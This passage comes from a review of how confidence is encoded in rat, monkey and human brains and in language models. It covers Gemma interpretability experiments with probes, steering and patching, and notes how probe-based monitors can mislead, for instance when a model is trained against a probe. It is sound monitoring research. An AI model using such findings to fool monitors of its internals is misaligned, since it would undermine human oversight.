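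For decoding the choice, the overall average was as good as the best single group. With separate weights for each neuron, the AUROC for left against right was 0.96, but using the same weights to predict whether the choice was correct gave an AUROC of only 0.57. The weights for choice and the weights for accuracy pointed in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25 (identical directions would give 1 and perpendicular ones 0). A monitor therefore needs the right weights as well as the right neurons. It could also lose a signal if it averages activity before its probe reads it.

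Some of the 0.72 probably comes from distinguishing easy trials from hard ones, since the neurons carry information about motion strength and decision time, which both predict accuracy. But the decoder did more than recognise difficulty, because at a given motion strength it assigned higher confidence to correct choices than to wrong ones, as people do in a similar task.

### Did the monkeys use the signal?

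The monkeys in these recordings never reported their confidence. Zylberberg and Shadlen acknowledge that the monkeys may not have used the signal, but note that other brain areas could easily compute the weighted sum. The recordings also can't separate confidence from the expectation of juice, because the monkeys earned juice by answering correctly.

Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch (2024), in *Neural basis of concurrent deliberation toward a choice and degree of confidence*, had two monkeys report their confidence. With one eye movement to one of four targets, the monkeys chose both a direction and a high or low bet. A high bet earned more juice if the direction was right and led to a delay of two to three seconds if it was wrong. The monkeys were more accurate when they bet high, but they still did well when they bet low, so a low bet did not simply mean they had stopped paying attention.

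The researchers could decode both the choice and the bet from 407 LIP neurons, starting about 200 milliseconds after the dots began to move. They found no separate sets of neurons for the two. On trials with purely random motion, the choice decoder's output was more decisive when the bet decoder predicted a high bet.

This experiment has a different weakness. The high and low bets required eye movements to different places, and LIP neurons respond to planned eye movements, so the decoder may have picked up where the monkey planned to look as well as its confidence. The recordings without bets avoid this problem, but they include no behavior based on confidence that could be compared with the signal.

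Silencing LIP would provide useful evidence, but even the area's role in the choice is disputed. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* (2018) cites an experiment in which silencing LIP neurons did not affect monkeys' accuracy at judging motion. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch cite a similar null result, but also at least four studies that support a causal role for LIP in decisions based on vision.

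### Suppressing the evidence shifts both, for a while

The motion evidence comes largely from the middle temporal area (MT), where each neuron responds most strongly to motion in a particular direction. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination and decision confidence*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used a light-sensitive protein to suppress small clusters of MT neurons that responded most strongly to similar directions. Two monkeys performed the sure-bet task over 23 sessions, and on a random half of trials red light suppressed the neurons while the dots were moving.

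If the suppressed neurons prefer leftward motion, leftward motion should seem weaker to the monkey. It should choose left less often, and the display that makes it most unsure should now contain some leftward motion. If choice and confidence depend on the same evidence, the two shifts should be about equal.

That is roughly what happened in the first 500 trials of the longer sessions. The choice curve shifted by 3.5 percentage points of coherence and the sure-bet curve by 3.8, although the evidence for the second shift was borderline (p = 0.05). These figures come from trials on which the light clearly reduced firing, pooled across ten sessions. Most individual sessions showed no reliable effect.

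Later in the same sessions, both shifts were close to zero, although the light still reduced firing, by an average of 40 per cent compared with 28 per cent early on. Even in the first 500 trials, the effect appeared only when the dots moved for less than about 350 milliseconds.

| Shift caused by suppressing MT, in points of coherence | Choice | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| First 500 trials | 3.5 | 3.8 |
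| Later trials | 0.7 | about 0 |
| Short displays, first 500 trials | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Long displays, first 500 trials | 0.6 | about 0 |

Fetsch and colleagues suggest that other areas detect that the suppressed neurons have become unreliable and rely on other evidence instead, though they call this speculative. Learning from reward is an unlikely explanation, because the monkeys earned slightly more on trials with the light than without it. In earlier experiments, electrical stimulation of the same area also shifted choice and confidence together, but that effect lasted the whole session.

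An experimenter who tested only the later trials might have concluded that MT doesn't matter for this task. Similar compensation may explain why silencing LIP didn't impair decisions. It would also be a problem for a monitor, because a probe with fixed weights on the suppressed neurons would have kept underestimating leftward motion after the monkey's own judgements had recovered.

Unlike silencing the rats' orbitofrontal cortex, suppressing MT disturbed both choice and confidence, as one would expect if MT supplies evidence for both. According to Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, inactivating the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain, affects behaviour that depends on confidence without affecting decisions.

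### An artificial network with similar units

Webb and colleagues also trained artificial networks to classify images and estimate the probability that their answers were correct. Each network's penultimate layer feeds two outputs, one for the answer and one for confidence. In a version based on the sure-bet task, the network either judged which way a striped pattern tilted or opted out for a small guaranteed reward.

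Many units in the penultimate layer of this version behaved like the LIP neurons. They were most active when the network chose their preferred direction, less active when it opted out, and least active when it chose the other direction. This pattern was statistically reliable in 97 of 100 trained networks. The activity of other units predicted whether the network would opt out, regardless of the direction it favoured, and many units fell between the two types.

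In networks trained to tell two handwritten digits apart, two directions in the penultimate layer accounted for more than 97 per cent of the variation in activity. One predicted the answer and the other predicted the confidence, with the value along the second close to the absolute value along the first. Confidence was therefore easy to decode, but it largely reflected how strong the evidence was, regardless of which answer it favoured.

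Simulated lesions to this layer did not reproduce the selective loss of confidence seen in animals and patients. The researchers think one reason is that the units for choice and confidence are mixed together, since training doesn't push units with similar functions to cluster, so a lesion can't easily remove one function and spare the other. The network also lacks feedback between layers, which may matter for what these brain regions do.

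Adding random noise to the same layer, by contrast, reduced the network's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones more than it reduced accuracy. Whether confidence appears separable from the decision at a given location can therefore depend on the intervention used.

Reducing activity in the first layer to 1 per cent of its normal level had the most selective effect. The network could still classify many images, but its confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. By the criterion applied to the rats, the first layer would look like a place that handles confidence, even though all the information about the image that reaches either output passes through it.

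## Humans: confidence signals spread over many regions

People can say how sure they are, so experimenters don't have to infer their confidence from how long they wait or how they bet. But experimenters can't silence part of a healthy person's brain with a drug, and most of the human evidence is correlations between brain activity and confidence ratings. Much of this evidence comes from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen over several seconds in small blocks of tissue called voxels. *Thinking about thinking*, a meta-analysis of 47 imaging studies, found that judging one's own performance consistently involves the medial and lateral prefrontal cortex.

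### Before, during and after the choice

In *Neural and computational underpinnings of biased confidence in human reinforcement learning* (2023), Ting, Salem-Garcia and colleagues scanned the brains of 40 people who were learning by trial and error which of two abstract symbols was the better choice. After each choice, participants rated the probability that it was correct, from 50 to 100 per cent. While the symbols were on the screen and participants could not yet respond, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner side of the frontal lobes, rose with confidence. Activity in a parietal and frontal network that included the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, fell as confidence rose.

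The two signals differed in more than direction. With some pairs of symbols, people could only win money, and with others they could only lose it. They chose equally well in both cases but were more confident when playing for gains. The ventromedial signal included this bias, while the signal in the upper and outer prefrontal cortex tracked only how confidence grew as people learned each kind of pair.

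A monitor that read the ventromedial signal would therefore predict people's ratings well but reproduce their bias. The other signal is flawed too, because it didn't reflect the improvement in people's accuracy when they also saw what the rejected symbol would have paid.

fMRI measures blood oxygen, which changes too slowly to show the order of events within a decision. *Human VMPFC encodes early signatures of confidence in perceptual decisions* (2018) combined fMRI with EEG, which records voltages on the scalp with millisecond timing. It found a confidence signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex that appeared while people were still judging moving dots, before they rated their confidence.

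Electrodes inside the brain can measure both the timing and the location of activity well. Goueytes, Stockart and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, recorded from 24 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted. The patients judged the direction of moving dots by steering a mouse to one of two circles, then rated their confidence from 0 (sure they were wrong) to 100 (sure they were right). The researchers treated the start of the mouse movement as the moment of decision.

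Of 102 recording sites that responded to the dots, 41 had activity that climbed faster before quick decisions, as if they were accumulating evidence. At nine of the 41, activity in the 400 milliseconds before the decision correlated with confidence. These nine were in the visual cortex, the parietal cortex and the pre-supplementary motor area, which helps prepare actions. In the 400 milliseconds after the decision, activity at 11 sites correlated with confidence, seven of them in the insula. When the researchers pooled sites by region, the effect in the pre-supplementary motor area disappeared before the decision, while the effect in the insula lasted well beyond it.

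The patients' behaviour fits this order. For 13 of the 15 patients modelled, confidence was easier to explain if evidence kept accumulating after the choice, for another 0.3 seconds on average. This is the postdecisional account described earlier, in which people can discover their own mistakes. But only six of the 102 sites distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, and the main analysis used only correct trials. The electrodes therefore located signals of how sure the patients felt, which is weaker evidence about where a monitor could detect errors.

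### Why confidence needed its own decoder

If confidence is just the strength of the evidence behind a choice, a decoder trained to read the choice should also reveal confidence. For example, if the decoder gives −2.4 on one trial (clearly left) and 0.3 on another (barely right), the person should be more confident on the first trial because its value is further from zero.

*Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* (Cortese, Amano and colleagues, 2016) tested this prediction with fMRI. Seventeen people judged the direction of moving dots and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers trained separate decoders to predict the perceived direction, whether the answer was correct, and whether confidence was high. They could decode correctness in every region they examined, from early visual areas to the prefrontal cortex, but they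 could decode confidence mostly in parietal and lateral prefrontal areas.

The researchers then took the absolute value of the direction decoder's output. As expected, it predicted whether answers were correct, but it didn't predict confidence in any region after they corrected for the number of tests, so they needed a separate decoder for confidence. A poor direction decoder can't fully explain this failure, because the same values did predict correctness.

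The separation may not be complete. Before the correction, the result predicted confidence slightly better than chance in two visual regions, and a simpler analysis found some relation in the earliest visual areas. With 17 people, the experiment could have missed a weak link. Still, the finding contrasts with the artificial networks of Webb and colleagues, in which confidence was close to the absolute value of the signal for the answer.

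### Paying people to change a decoder's output

Ten of the 17 returned for neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a measure of it. The others were unavailable, or their confidence decoders were too inaccurate to use. On each trial, participants tried to enlarge a disc, and a larger disc earned them more money. They didn't know that its size depended on how strongly their frontal and parietal activity resembled the decoder's pattern for high confidence. In another pair of sessions, at least a week apart, the disc grew when their activity more strongly resembled the pattern for low confidence. Half the participants did the low-confidence sessions first.

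Cortese and colleagues gave the ordinary dot task before and after each pair of sessions.

| Result | High-confidence training | Low-confidence training |
|---|---|---|
| Participants whose confidence moved as intended | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Estimated change in the first week, on the 4-point scale | +0.37 | about −0.13 |
| Accuracy on the dot task | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Correlation between success in training and change in confidence | 0.70 | 0.08 |
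| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers | Worse (p = 0.02) | No detectable change |

Confidence rose by about 20 per cent of its starting level. Of 20 changes, 16 went in the intended direction, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 0.6 per cent of the time. The evidence that confidence can be trained downwards is much weaker. Effects in the second week were far smaller than in the first, so the researchers multiplied them by about 2.6 before averaging. Even then, the decrease was only just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.047).

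With only a correlation, the decoder could have been detecting something that accompanies confidence, such as alertness. In this experiment, the researchers rewarded participants for changes in the decoder's output, and the participants' confidence later changed too. It rose after one kind of training and fell after the other. Participants earned about the same in both, so feeling well paid doesn't explain the difference. Their accuracy also stayed the same, so neither does better or worse evidence about the dots.

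The closest equivalent in a language model is steering, where the experimenter decides exactly what to add to the vector. The participants had to find their own way to enlarge the disc and may have changed other activity too. Cortese and colleagues checked for this and found that activity in visual areas was only weakly related to success in the targeted regions. The experiment is good evidence that these patterns, or something closely tied to them, can influence confidence. It doesn't show that ordinary confidence depends on them, because testing that would require a way to remove them.

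High-confidence training raised confidence mainly after wrong answers. That made confidence a poorer guide to accuracy, although the difference between the two kinds of training was not significant. Training a model against a probe, by rewarding it for the probe's output, could similarly change the property the probe measures and make the probe less informative.

### Does confidence depend on the anterior prefrontal cortex?

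Brain damage provides a more direct test of what a region contributes. *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) compared 7 patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex, 11 patients with temporal lobe damage and 19 healthy people. Participants judged which of two circles contained more dots and, in a separate task, which of two words they had studied. They rated their confidence after every answer.

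The researchers measured metacognitive efficiency as meta-d′/d′. The denominator comes from

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It measures how well someone can tell two stimuli apart. Meta-d′ is the value of d′ at which an ideal rater's confidence would separate right from wrong answers as well as the person's actual ratings do. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the information behind the choices.

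| Group | Correct, dots | Efficiency, dots | Efficiency, words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior prefrontal damage | 66% | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Temporal lobe damage | 66% | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Healthy | 65% | 0.88 | 1.09 |

The prefrontal patients were as accurate as the others and about as confident on average, but their confidence was a poor guide to which of their judgements about dots were right. For judgements about words, their confidence was as good a guide as the others'. The impairment resembles the effect of silencing the orbitofrontal cortex in rats, except that it was limited to one kind of judgement.

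Seven patients are too few to settle the matter, and their damage extended into neighbouring areas and the fibres that connect them. Lemaitre, Herbet and colleagues (2018) reported in *Preserved metacognitive ability despite unilateral or bilateral anterior prefrontal resection* that patients kept their metacognitive ability after surgeons removed anterior prefrontal tissue, sometimes on both sides. Science Trends' *Observing Mental Abilities In Patients* attributes this to redundancy, meaning that many subnetworks support the same function. If so, a region might contribute to confidence in a healthy brain without being necessary for it.

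Magnetic stimulation disturbs a brain region for only minutes, which avoids the problem of long-term recovery. In 2010, Rounis and colleagues applied rapid magnetic pulses to both sides of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in 20 people. They reported that participants' ratings became a worse guide to their accuracy on a visual task, while accuracy stayed at about 75 per cent.

Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, tried twice to replicate this and failed both times. The original study had found that meta-d′ minus d′ fell by about 0.4 relative to sham stimulation. In the first replication, they kept 53 of the 90 people they recruited, including 12 who received the original stimulation and 12 who received control pulses at the top of the head. Meta-d′ minus d′ rose by 0.06 relative to the control group.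 In the second, they kept 17 of 27 people, and it rose by 0.07 after stimulation.

The dispute is largely about the excluded participants. When almost all or almost none of someone's ratings are high, a single answer can change z a lot. If a person gives 100 wrong answers, being confident about two of them instead of one shifts z by 0.27, while being confident about 51 instead of 50 shifts it by 0.025. Bor and colleagues therefore excluded people with rates below 5 per cent or above 95 per cent. By that rule, 13 of the original 20 participants had at least one unusable block of trials.

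When the replicators put such people back into their first experiment, they found a significant difference, but it came more from an improvement in the control group than from a decline in the stimulated one. Critics, including some of the original authors, regarded this as a positive result that the exclusions had removed. The replicators called the criticisms misplaced in *Response to Ruby et al* (Bor, Barrett and colleagues, 2018). The exclusions seem well justified, which leaves the original finding with little support. But groups of 12 are small, and the replicators acknowledge that pulses at a safe intensity may be too weak to affect confidence.

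Stimulation at other sites has had different effects:

- Disrupting the lateral prefrontal cortex made people worse at judging their own accuracy about which way a face was turned, but not about its emotion, according to *Perceptual metacognition of human faces* (2020). The same paper cites an experiment in which longer stimulation, further forward, improved metacognition.
- In *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence* (2015), stimulating the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, lowered confidence in correct answers without affecting the visual judgement.
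- A weak current over the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex lowered confidence but not accuracy in *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias* (2025), although the statistical evidence was modest.

As with the rats' waiting times, a change in the average confidence rating is different from a weaker link between confidence and accuracy. A study that finds only a change in the average can't confirm one that found a loss of metacognitive efficiency.

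Imaging findings about the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, have also needed revision. An earlier study by Mazor and colleagues found regions that were most active when people were either very sure or very unsure. In the right frontopolar cortex, this U-shaped pattern was stronger when people judged whether a striped pattern was present than when they judged which way it tilted. In *Re-evaluating frontopolar and temporoparietal contributions to detection and discrimination confidence*, Mazor, Gong and Fleming (2023) preregistered their analysis, scanned 46 people and analysed data from 35 of them.

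The U-shaped pattern appeared again in several prefrontal, parietal and temporal regions, but the difference between the two tasks did not. In the medial frontopolar region, the data were 3.7 times as likely with no difference between the tasks as with one. A linear probe that received only the average activity of a U-shaped region could not separate the most confident answers from the least confident. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex would be a better place to read confidence, because activity there rose steadily with confidence in this study too.

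### One evaluation or several?

All these signals might be copies of a single evaluation that the brain sends wherever it is needed. The best evidence for this comes from decoders that work on a new task without refitting. *An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks and Predicts Confidence* (2025) trained a decoder on EEG recordings to distinguish errors from correct answers in a visual task. The decoder also distinguished them when people compared the pitch of sounds, and it predicted how confident people said they were. *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (2018) likewise found a signal around the anterior cingulate and pre-supplementary motor areas that predicted confidence in both memory and perception.

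Alternatively, "confidence" may be one word for several things. The studies did not all ask people the same question.

| Study | What people judged |
|---|---|
| Ting and colleagues | Whether they had chosen the better symbol, from a guess to certainty |
| Goueytes and colleagues | Whether their choice of direction was right, with the option of saying it was wrong |
| Haarsma and colleagues | Whether they had seen a striped pattern at all |
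| *Identification and disruption of a neural mechanism* | How well they would do on a decision they had not yet made |

In *Shared and Diverging Neural Dynamics Underlying False and Veridical Perception*, Haarsma, Hetenyi and Kok (2025) decoded this kind of confidence from magnetic recordings of 23 people, even when the screen showed only noise. They note that it is probably closer to visibility than to confidence in a decision. In the last study in the table, from 2021, stimulating the anterior lateral prefrontal cortex led people to take on perceptual decisions that they then got wrong. That site may be important for predicting success but not contribute to confidence after a choice.

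Even when the question is the same, reporting confidence involves more than estimating it. In two fMRI experiments, Yeon, Shekhar and Rahnev (2020, *Overlapping and unique neural circuits are activated during perceptual decision making*) found that deciding and rating confidence activated mostly the same regions, but that rating activated some additional ones. The additional regions could be involved in choosing a number or pressing a button. The overlap is also hard to interpret, because a voxel can contain separate groups of neurons for deciding and for rating confidence.

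Asadpour and Wong-Lin (2025) argue in *Effective connectivity predicts distributed neural coding of perceptual decision confidence* that confidence and response speed involve different networks. They used combined EEG and fMRI data from 17 people who judged moving dots. Their results are weaker evidence for several signals than they appear, because they chose the regions for the two models from separate fMRI comparisons, which built in some difference between the networks.

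The results of Ting and colleagues and those from the lesion patients are harder to explain with identical copies. If every region received the same evaluation, the bias towards gains should have appeared in both networks, and damage that impaired confidence about dots should usually have impaired confidence about words. A shared signal that different regions combine with other information would explain both these exceptions and why decoders transfer between tasks. A probe's success on a new task would then depend on whether it had learned the shared part or something specific to the region and the question.

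## Gemma 3: tracing a stated confidence through the network

An experimenter can repeat a trial exactly in a language model while changing one signal, which isn't possible in a brain. Kumaran and colleagues did this to find where Gemma 3 27B forms the confidence it states in words. They found a signal at the line break after the answer, before any request for a rating, and changing that signal changed the rating. A probe could read the same information one token later, but changing it there had no effect on the rating.

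### One prompt, token by token

Gemma first answered several thousand trivia questions. It then saw each question again with its own answer and rated how likely the answer was to be correct. For a question about the capital of Australia, the second prompt would contain, in order:

1. An opening line introducing a question and an answer that Gemma gave earlier.
2. The question, then the label "Answer" and a colon. When a model writes an answer, the vector at this colon determines the answer's first token.
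3. The answer, "Sydney".
4. A newline, the line break that ends the answer.
5. The next token, which begins more than a hundred tokens of instructions. These list ten classes of confidence, from "No chance" (0 to 10 per cent) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100 per cent).
6. The label "Confidence" and a final colon. The vector at this colon determines the rating.

The researchers worded the classes so that each began with a different token, which let them identify the rating from Gemma's first token. They also told Gemma not to explain itself, so it had no written reasoning to draw on.

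The researchers compared two hypotheses. Gemma might compute its confidence only on request, using attention from the final colon back to the question and answer. Or it might compute its confidence as soon as the answer is complete, store the result at the newline and retrieve it when the rating is due. Attention reaches only backwards, so the vector at the newline can't contain anything about the request for a rating, which comes later. If Gemma computes confidence only on request, there should be no confidence signal at the newline to interfere with.

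Gemma originally wrote its answers after a prompt that began with the confidence instructions, but the second prompt put those instructions after the answer. The experiments therefore show that Gemma assesses an answer it is reading before anyone asks for a rating. They are less direct evidence that it assesses an answer while writing it. The opening line about an earlier answer may itself encourage an assessment.

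### Changing the signal at one location

To steer Gemma's stated confidence, the researchers took the difference between the average vectors for 25 answers it had rated "Almost certain" and 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so this difference could not simply reflect whether an answer was right. They scaled it to 6 or 15 per cent of the length of the vector at one position and layer, then added it to that vector or subtracted it. This raised or lowered the stated confidence most in layers 21–25 at the newline and in layers 30–35 at the final colon. The order fits the storage hypothesis, in which the signal reaches the newline first.

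For patching, they first corrupted the answer by replacing the starting vector of each of its tokens with an average from other trials. On 200 trials that had originally received high ratings, confidence dropped to the lowest class. Restoring the newline's original vector at layer 25 recovered 24.3 per cent of the lost confidence. For example, a rating that had dropped from 0.85 to 0.05 would rise to about 0.24. Restoring the final colon's vector recovered nearly all of the lost confidence, but only in late layers. This is unsurprising because the model converts that vector directly into the rating.

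Ablation produced a similar pattern. At the newline, it partly disrupted the ratings, most of all at layer 25. At the final colon, the disruption began after layer 30.

These results leave open whether the newline holds a confidence signal or just a summary of the answer, from which a later layer works out the confidence. In the swaps, a newline vector from a low-confidence trial lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer to another question, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. The effect peaked at layer 26. Any foreign vector might disturb the model, but swapping vectors between trials with the same level of confidence had much less effect. The vectors therefore carried information specific to confidence from one question to another.

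| Position | Can a probe read confidence? | Steering | Restoring the original vector | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon before the answer | Weakly | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Newline after the answer | Yes | Strongest in layers 21–25 | 24.3% recovery at layer 25 | Partial disruption, peak at layer 25 |
| Next token | Yes | No effect | −1.4% recovery | No effect |
| Final colon | Yes | Strongest in layers 30–35 | Almost full recovery in late layers | Partial disruption after layer 30 |

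The comparison with the next token also addresses a common worry about interventions, that an unnatural vector may simply break the model. The stronger steering pushed the newline's vector slightly outside the range that Kumaran and colleagues observed across ordinary trials. But it moved the next token's vector about as far, and steering there didn't change the ratings.

### Following the signal through attention

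Attention is the only way for information to move from one token to another, so blocking it between two positions can show which route the signal takes. In the original prompt, blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer made almost no difference. Blocking its attention to the newline had almost no effect either, probably because the signal could travel through the instructions in between. The researchers therefore wrote a much shorter prompt that asked for a single digit from 0 to 9. They blocked one link at a time across 12 neighbouring layers and counted how often the digit changed.

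| Blocked link in the short prompt | Ratings that changed | Layers with the strongest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon to question and answer | About 10% | No effect beyond the control |
| Final colon to next token (control) | About 10% | – |
| Final colon to newline | About 21% | 30–36 |
| Newline to answer | About 20% | 22–28 |

The newline thus gathers information from the answer in the middle layers, and the final colon reads it from the newline several layers later. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the final colon does not compute confidence from scratch. Their evidence for this is that blocking a link had no effect. They acknowledge that this calls for caution, since information may have moved at layers outside the block.

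Other tests with the long prompt suggest that the newline can carry much of the signal by itself, but not all of it. When the researchers stopped every later token from attending to the last token of the answer, 50 per cent of ratings changed, but when they let only the newline attend to it, 20 per cent changed.

### Readable where nothing happens

Linear probes could decode confidence from the newline at earlier layers than from any other position tested. At later layers, they could also decode it from the next token and from an earlier colon in the instructions. Steering at either of these two positions had no effect. Attention had presumably copied the information there, but the final colon did not depend on those copies. The brain studies rarely allowed such a clean comparison, because experimenters who can decode confidence from two regions can seldom alter each one separately on the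 same trial.

The choice of layer raises the same problem. The newline's activations improved the prediction of stated confidence most at about layer 40, but steering, patching, ablation and swaps at the newline all worked best between layers 21 and 26. By layer 40, the model has already copied the needed information to the final colon, though the signal remains in the newline's residual stream. A researcher who chose the layer with the best probe score would have read the signal where it was clear but no longer had much effect on the stated confidence.

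### What token probabilities leave out

If stated confidence simply reported how probable the answer's tokens had been, it would be a first-order signal, and a monitor could use the token probabilities directly. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with six summaries of those probabilities, such as their average on a logarithmic scale and the value for the least probable token. Together, the six explained 10 per cent of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the newline's vector at layer 40 explained a further 38 per cent:

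variance explained by both (48%) − variance explained by token probabilities (10%) = variance only the newline explains (38%)

The 38 per cent may be an underestimate. In a separate analysis that tuned the probe's penalty on large weights, the newline alone explained about 75 per cent and the colon before the answer about 20 per cent. The researchers see this as support for a second-order account, in which the model evaluates how well the finished answer fits the question.

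But these percentages measure how well one can predict Gemma's stated confidence, not how accurate that confidence is. The stated confidence contained a great deal of information that was missing from the token probabilities, yet it was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average token probability.

### Detecting an error and correcting it

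In their error-correction study, Kumaran and colleagues asked whether the newline signal also helps Gemma detect its own mistakes. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence. It was then shown each answer again, replied Y or N to indicate whether the answer was correct, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 per cent. The model accepted 98 per cent of its correct answers, but also about 68 per cent of its wrong ones.

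The researchers trained probes on the newline at layer 30, before the request to check the answer, and compared them with the best prediction from the model's visible behaviour. For the Y/N reply, this baseline combined token probabilities, stated confidence and whether the answer was correct.

| What the probe predicts | Best behavioural predictor (AUROC) | Newline probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| The Y/N reply, all answers | 0.908 | 0.986 |
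| The Y/N reply, wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether Gemma changes a wrong answer | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether the changed answer is right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The probe detected more than certain topics or phrasings, since a classifier given word frequencies and text lengths reached only 0.564 on the Y/N reply. It also measured more than how hard the question was. The researchers estimated how reliably Gemma knew each answer by sampling 20 responses, then trained a second probe to predict that estimate. The two probes' weights were almost perpendicular.

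The 0.986 figure measures how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict on its answer. That verdict is often wrong, so the figure is not the accuracy of an error detector. Given the acceptance rates above, a monitor that predicted every reply perfectly and flagged each N would catch only about a third of the errors. Its AUROC as a yes/no score for correctness would be about 0.65, compared with 0.76 for the token probabilities in the same experiment. A probe's graded score could do better than a simple flag, but the 0.986 figure is little evidence of whether it does.

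Predicting successful correction is closer to a test of real knowledge, because success depends on the right answer. The probe's AUROC of 0.614 is modest and comes from only 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, but nothing visible in the model's behaviour helped predict which changes would succeed. The newline probe did much better when Gemma was shown wrong answers written by another model, with AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.86. In most of those cases, though, Gemma had already answered the question correctly on its own.

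The interventions again showed that information can be present at a token without affecting the reply. Corrupting the answer reduced d′, which measures how well Gemma tells its right answers from its wrong ones, from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the newline at layer 30 brought d′ back to 0.89, recovering about 74 per cent of the loss. Restoring the next token, or one nine tokens after the newline, had no effect, although probes could predict the reply from later tokens such as these.

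Ablating the newline alone also did nothing, because the last token of the answer carried much of the same information:

| Vectors ablated at layer 27 | d′ |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Newline | About 1.2 |
| Last answer token | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.31 |

The directions that the probes found generalized only partly across tasks. The researchers repeated the experiment on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A probe trained on this sentence task predicted Gemma's Y/N replies to trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.934. A probe trained on trivia reached only 0.587 on the sentence task, compared with 0.868 for a probe trained on the sentence task itself.

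### Commitment or correctness?

A confidence rating can affect behaviour without being accurate. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain, similar to the sure bet that Kiani and Shadlen offered their monkeys. Gemma 3 27B abstained less when steered towards high confidence and more when steered towards low confidence. The steering direction came from trials that differed in the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so it may have included some of the decision itself. In all four models analysed, stated confidence predicted abstention independently of token probabilities, even though it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

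Kumaran (2026) examined this discrepancy in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. A model answered a question and rated its confidence without being told that a further choice would follow. It then saw its answer again and either committed to it, by showing it to a fictitious user, or abstained. Kumaran computed two AUROCs for each confidence measure on the same trials, one for predicting the decision and one for predicting whether the answer was right.

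Across eight models and several datasets, prompts and rating formats, stated confidence scored 0.16 higher on average for the decision than for correctness. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two. The gap for stated confidence was about the same size in models that reasoned at length before answering and in those that did not, and it remained when the prompt no longer urged caution.

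A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.5. Its confidence then predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1, however poorly it separates right answers from wrong ones.

Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict and tested what was left. In the models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). In the reverse test, the part of the token probabilities that stated confidence could not predict still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence includes a readiness to commit that is separate from evidence about the truth.

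The conclusion depends on where the errors in stated confidence arise. If they arise only when the model puts its confidence into words, they should not affect a later decision, as Kumaran assumes. But if the model bases both its rating and its decision on a mistaken estimate of its own correctness, the same mistake will appear in both. The remainder would then predict abstention even if the model had no separate readiness to commit. The experiment cannot easily distinguish these cases, but in both, the rating gives a monitor better evidence of what the model will do than of whether it is right.

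Kumaran found the same imbalance inside Gemma 4 31B. The probes read the token immediately after the answer, which in this model is an end-of-turn marker. That token comes before the prompt that offered the choice to abstain.

| Position in Gemma 4 31B | Later decision to commit or abstain (AUROC) | Correctness of the answer (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Immediately after the answer | 0.94 | 0.66 |

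The score of 0.94 came from layer 38, where the directions for the decision and for correctness were almost perpendicular. The correctness score levelled off by about layer 30. The internal probe was no better at catching wrong answers than a combination of two of the model's outputs, its ratings and its token probabilities, but it scored about 0.12 higher than the outputs at predicting the decision.

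Gemma 3 27B showed a similar imbalance, strongest at layer 32. This fits the error-correction study, where the newline probe predicted Gemma's reply very well but the correct answer much less well. Both results suggest training and scoring a monitor's probe on whether answers are true, even at a location the model demonstrably uses.

Steering gave some evidence that Gemma 4 uses information specific to its stated confidence when deciding whether to abstain. Kumaran took the direction from low to high stated confidence, removed its overlap with the corresponding direction for token probabilities, and added the remainder while the model was deciding. Steering towards low confidence increased abstention. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model seldom abstained to begin with. The token-probability direction also shifted the decision after its overlap with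 stated confidence was removed. In Gemma 3 27B, the two directions were too similar to separate in this way.

### When token probabilities behave like a rat's confidence

Token probabilities did well in these comparisons, but a score can predict correctness without being a proper estimate of it. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) applied the standard used for the rats, that confidence should rise on right choices and fall on wrong ones as the task gets easier.

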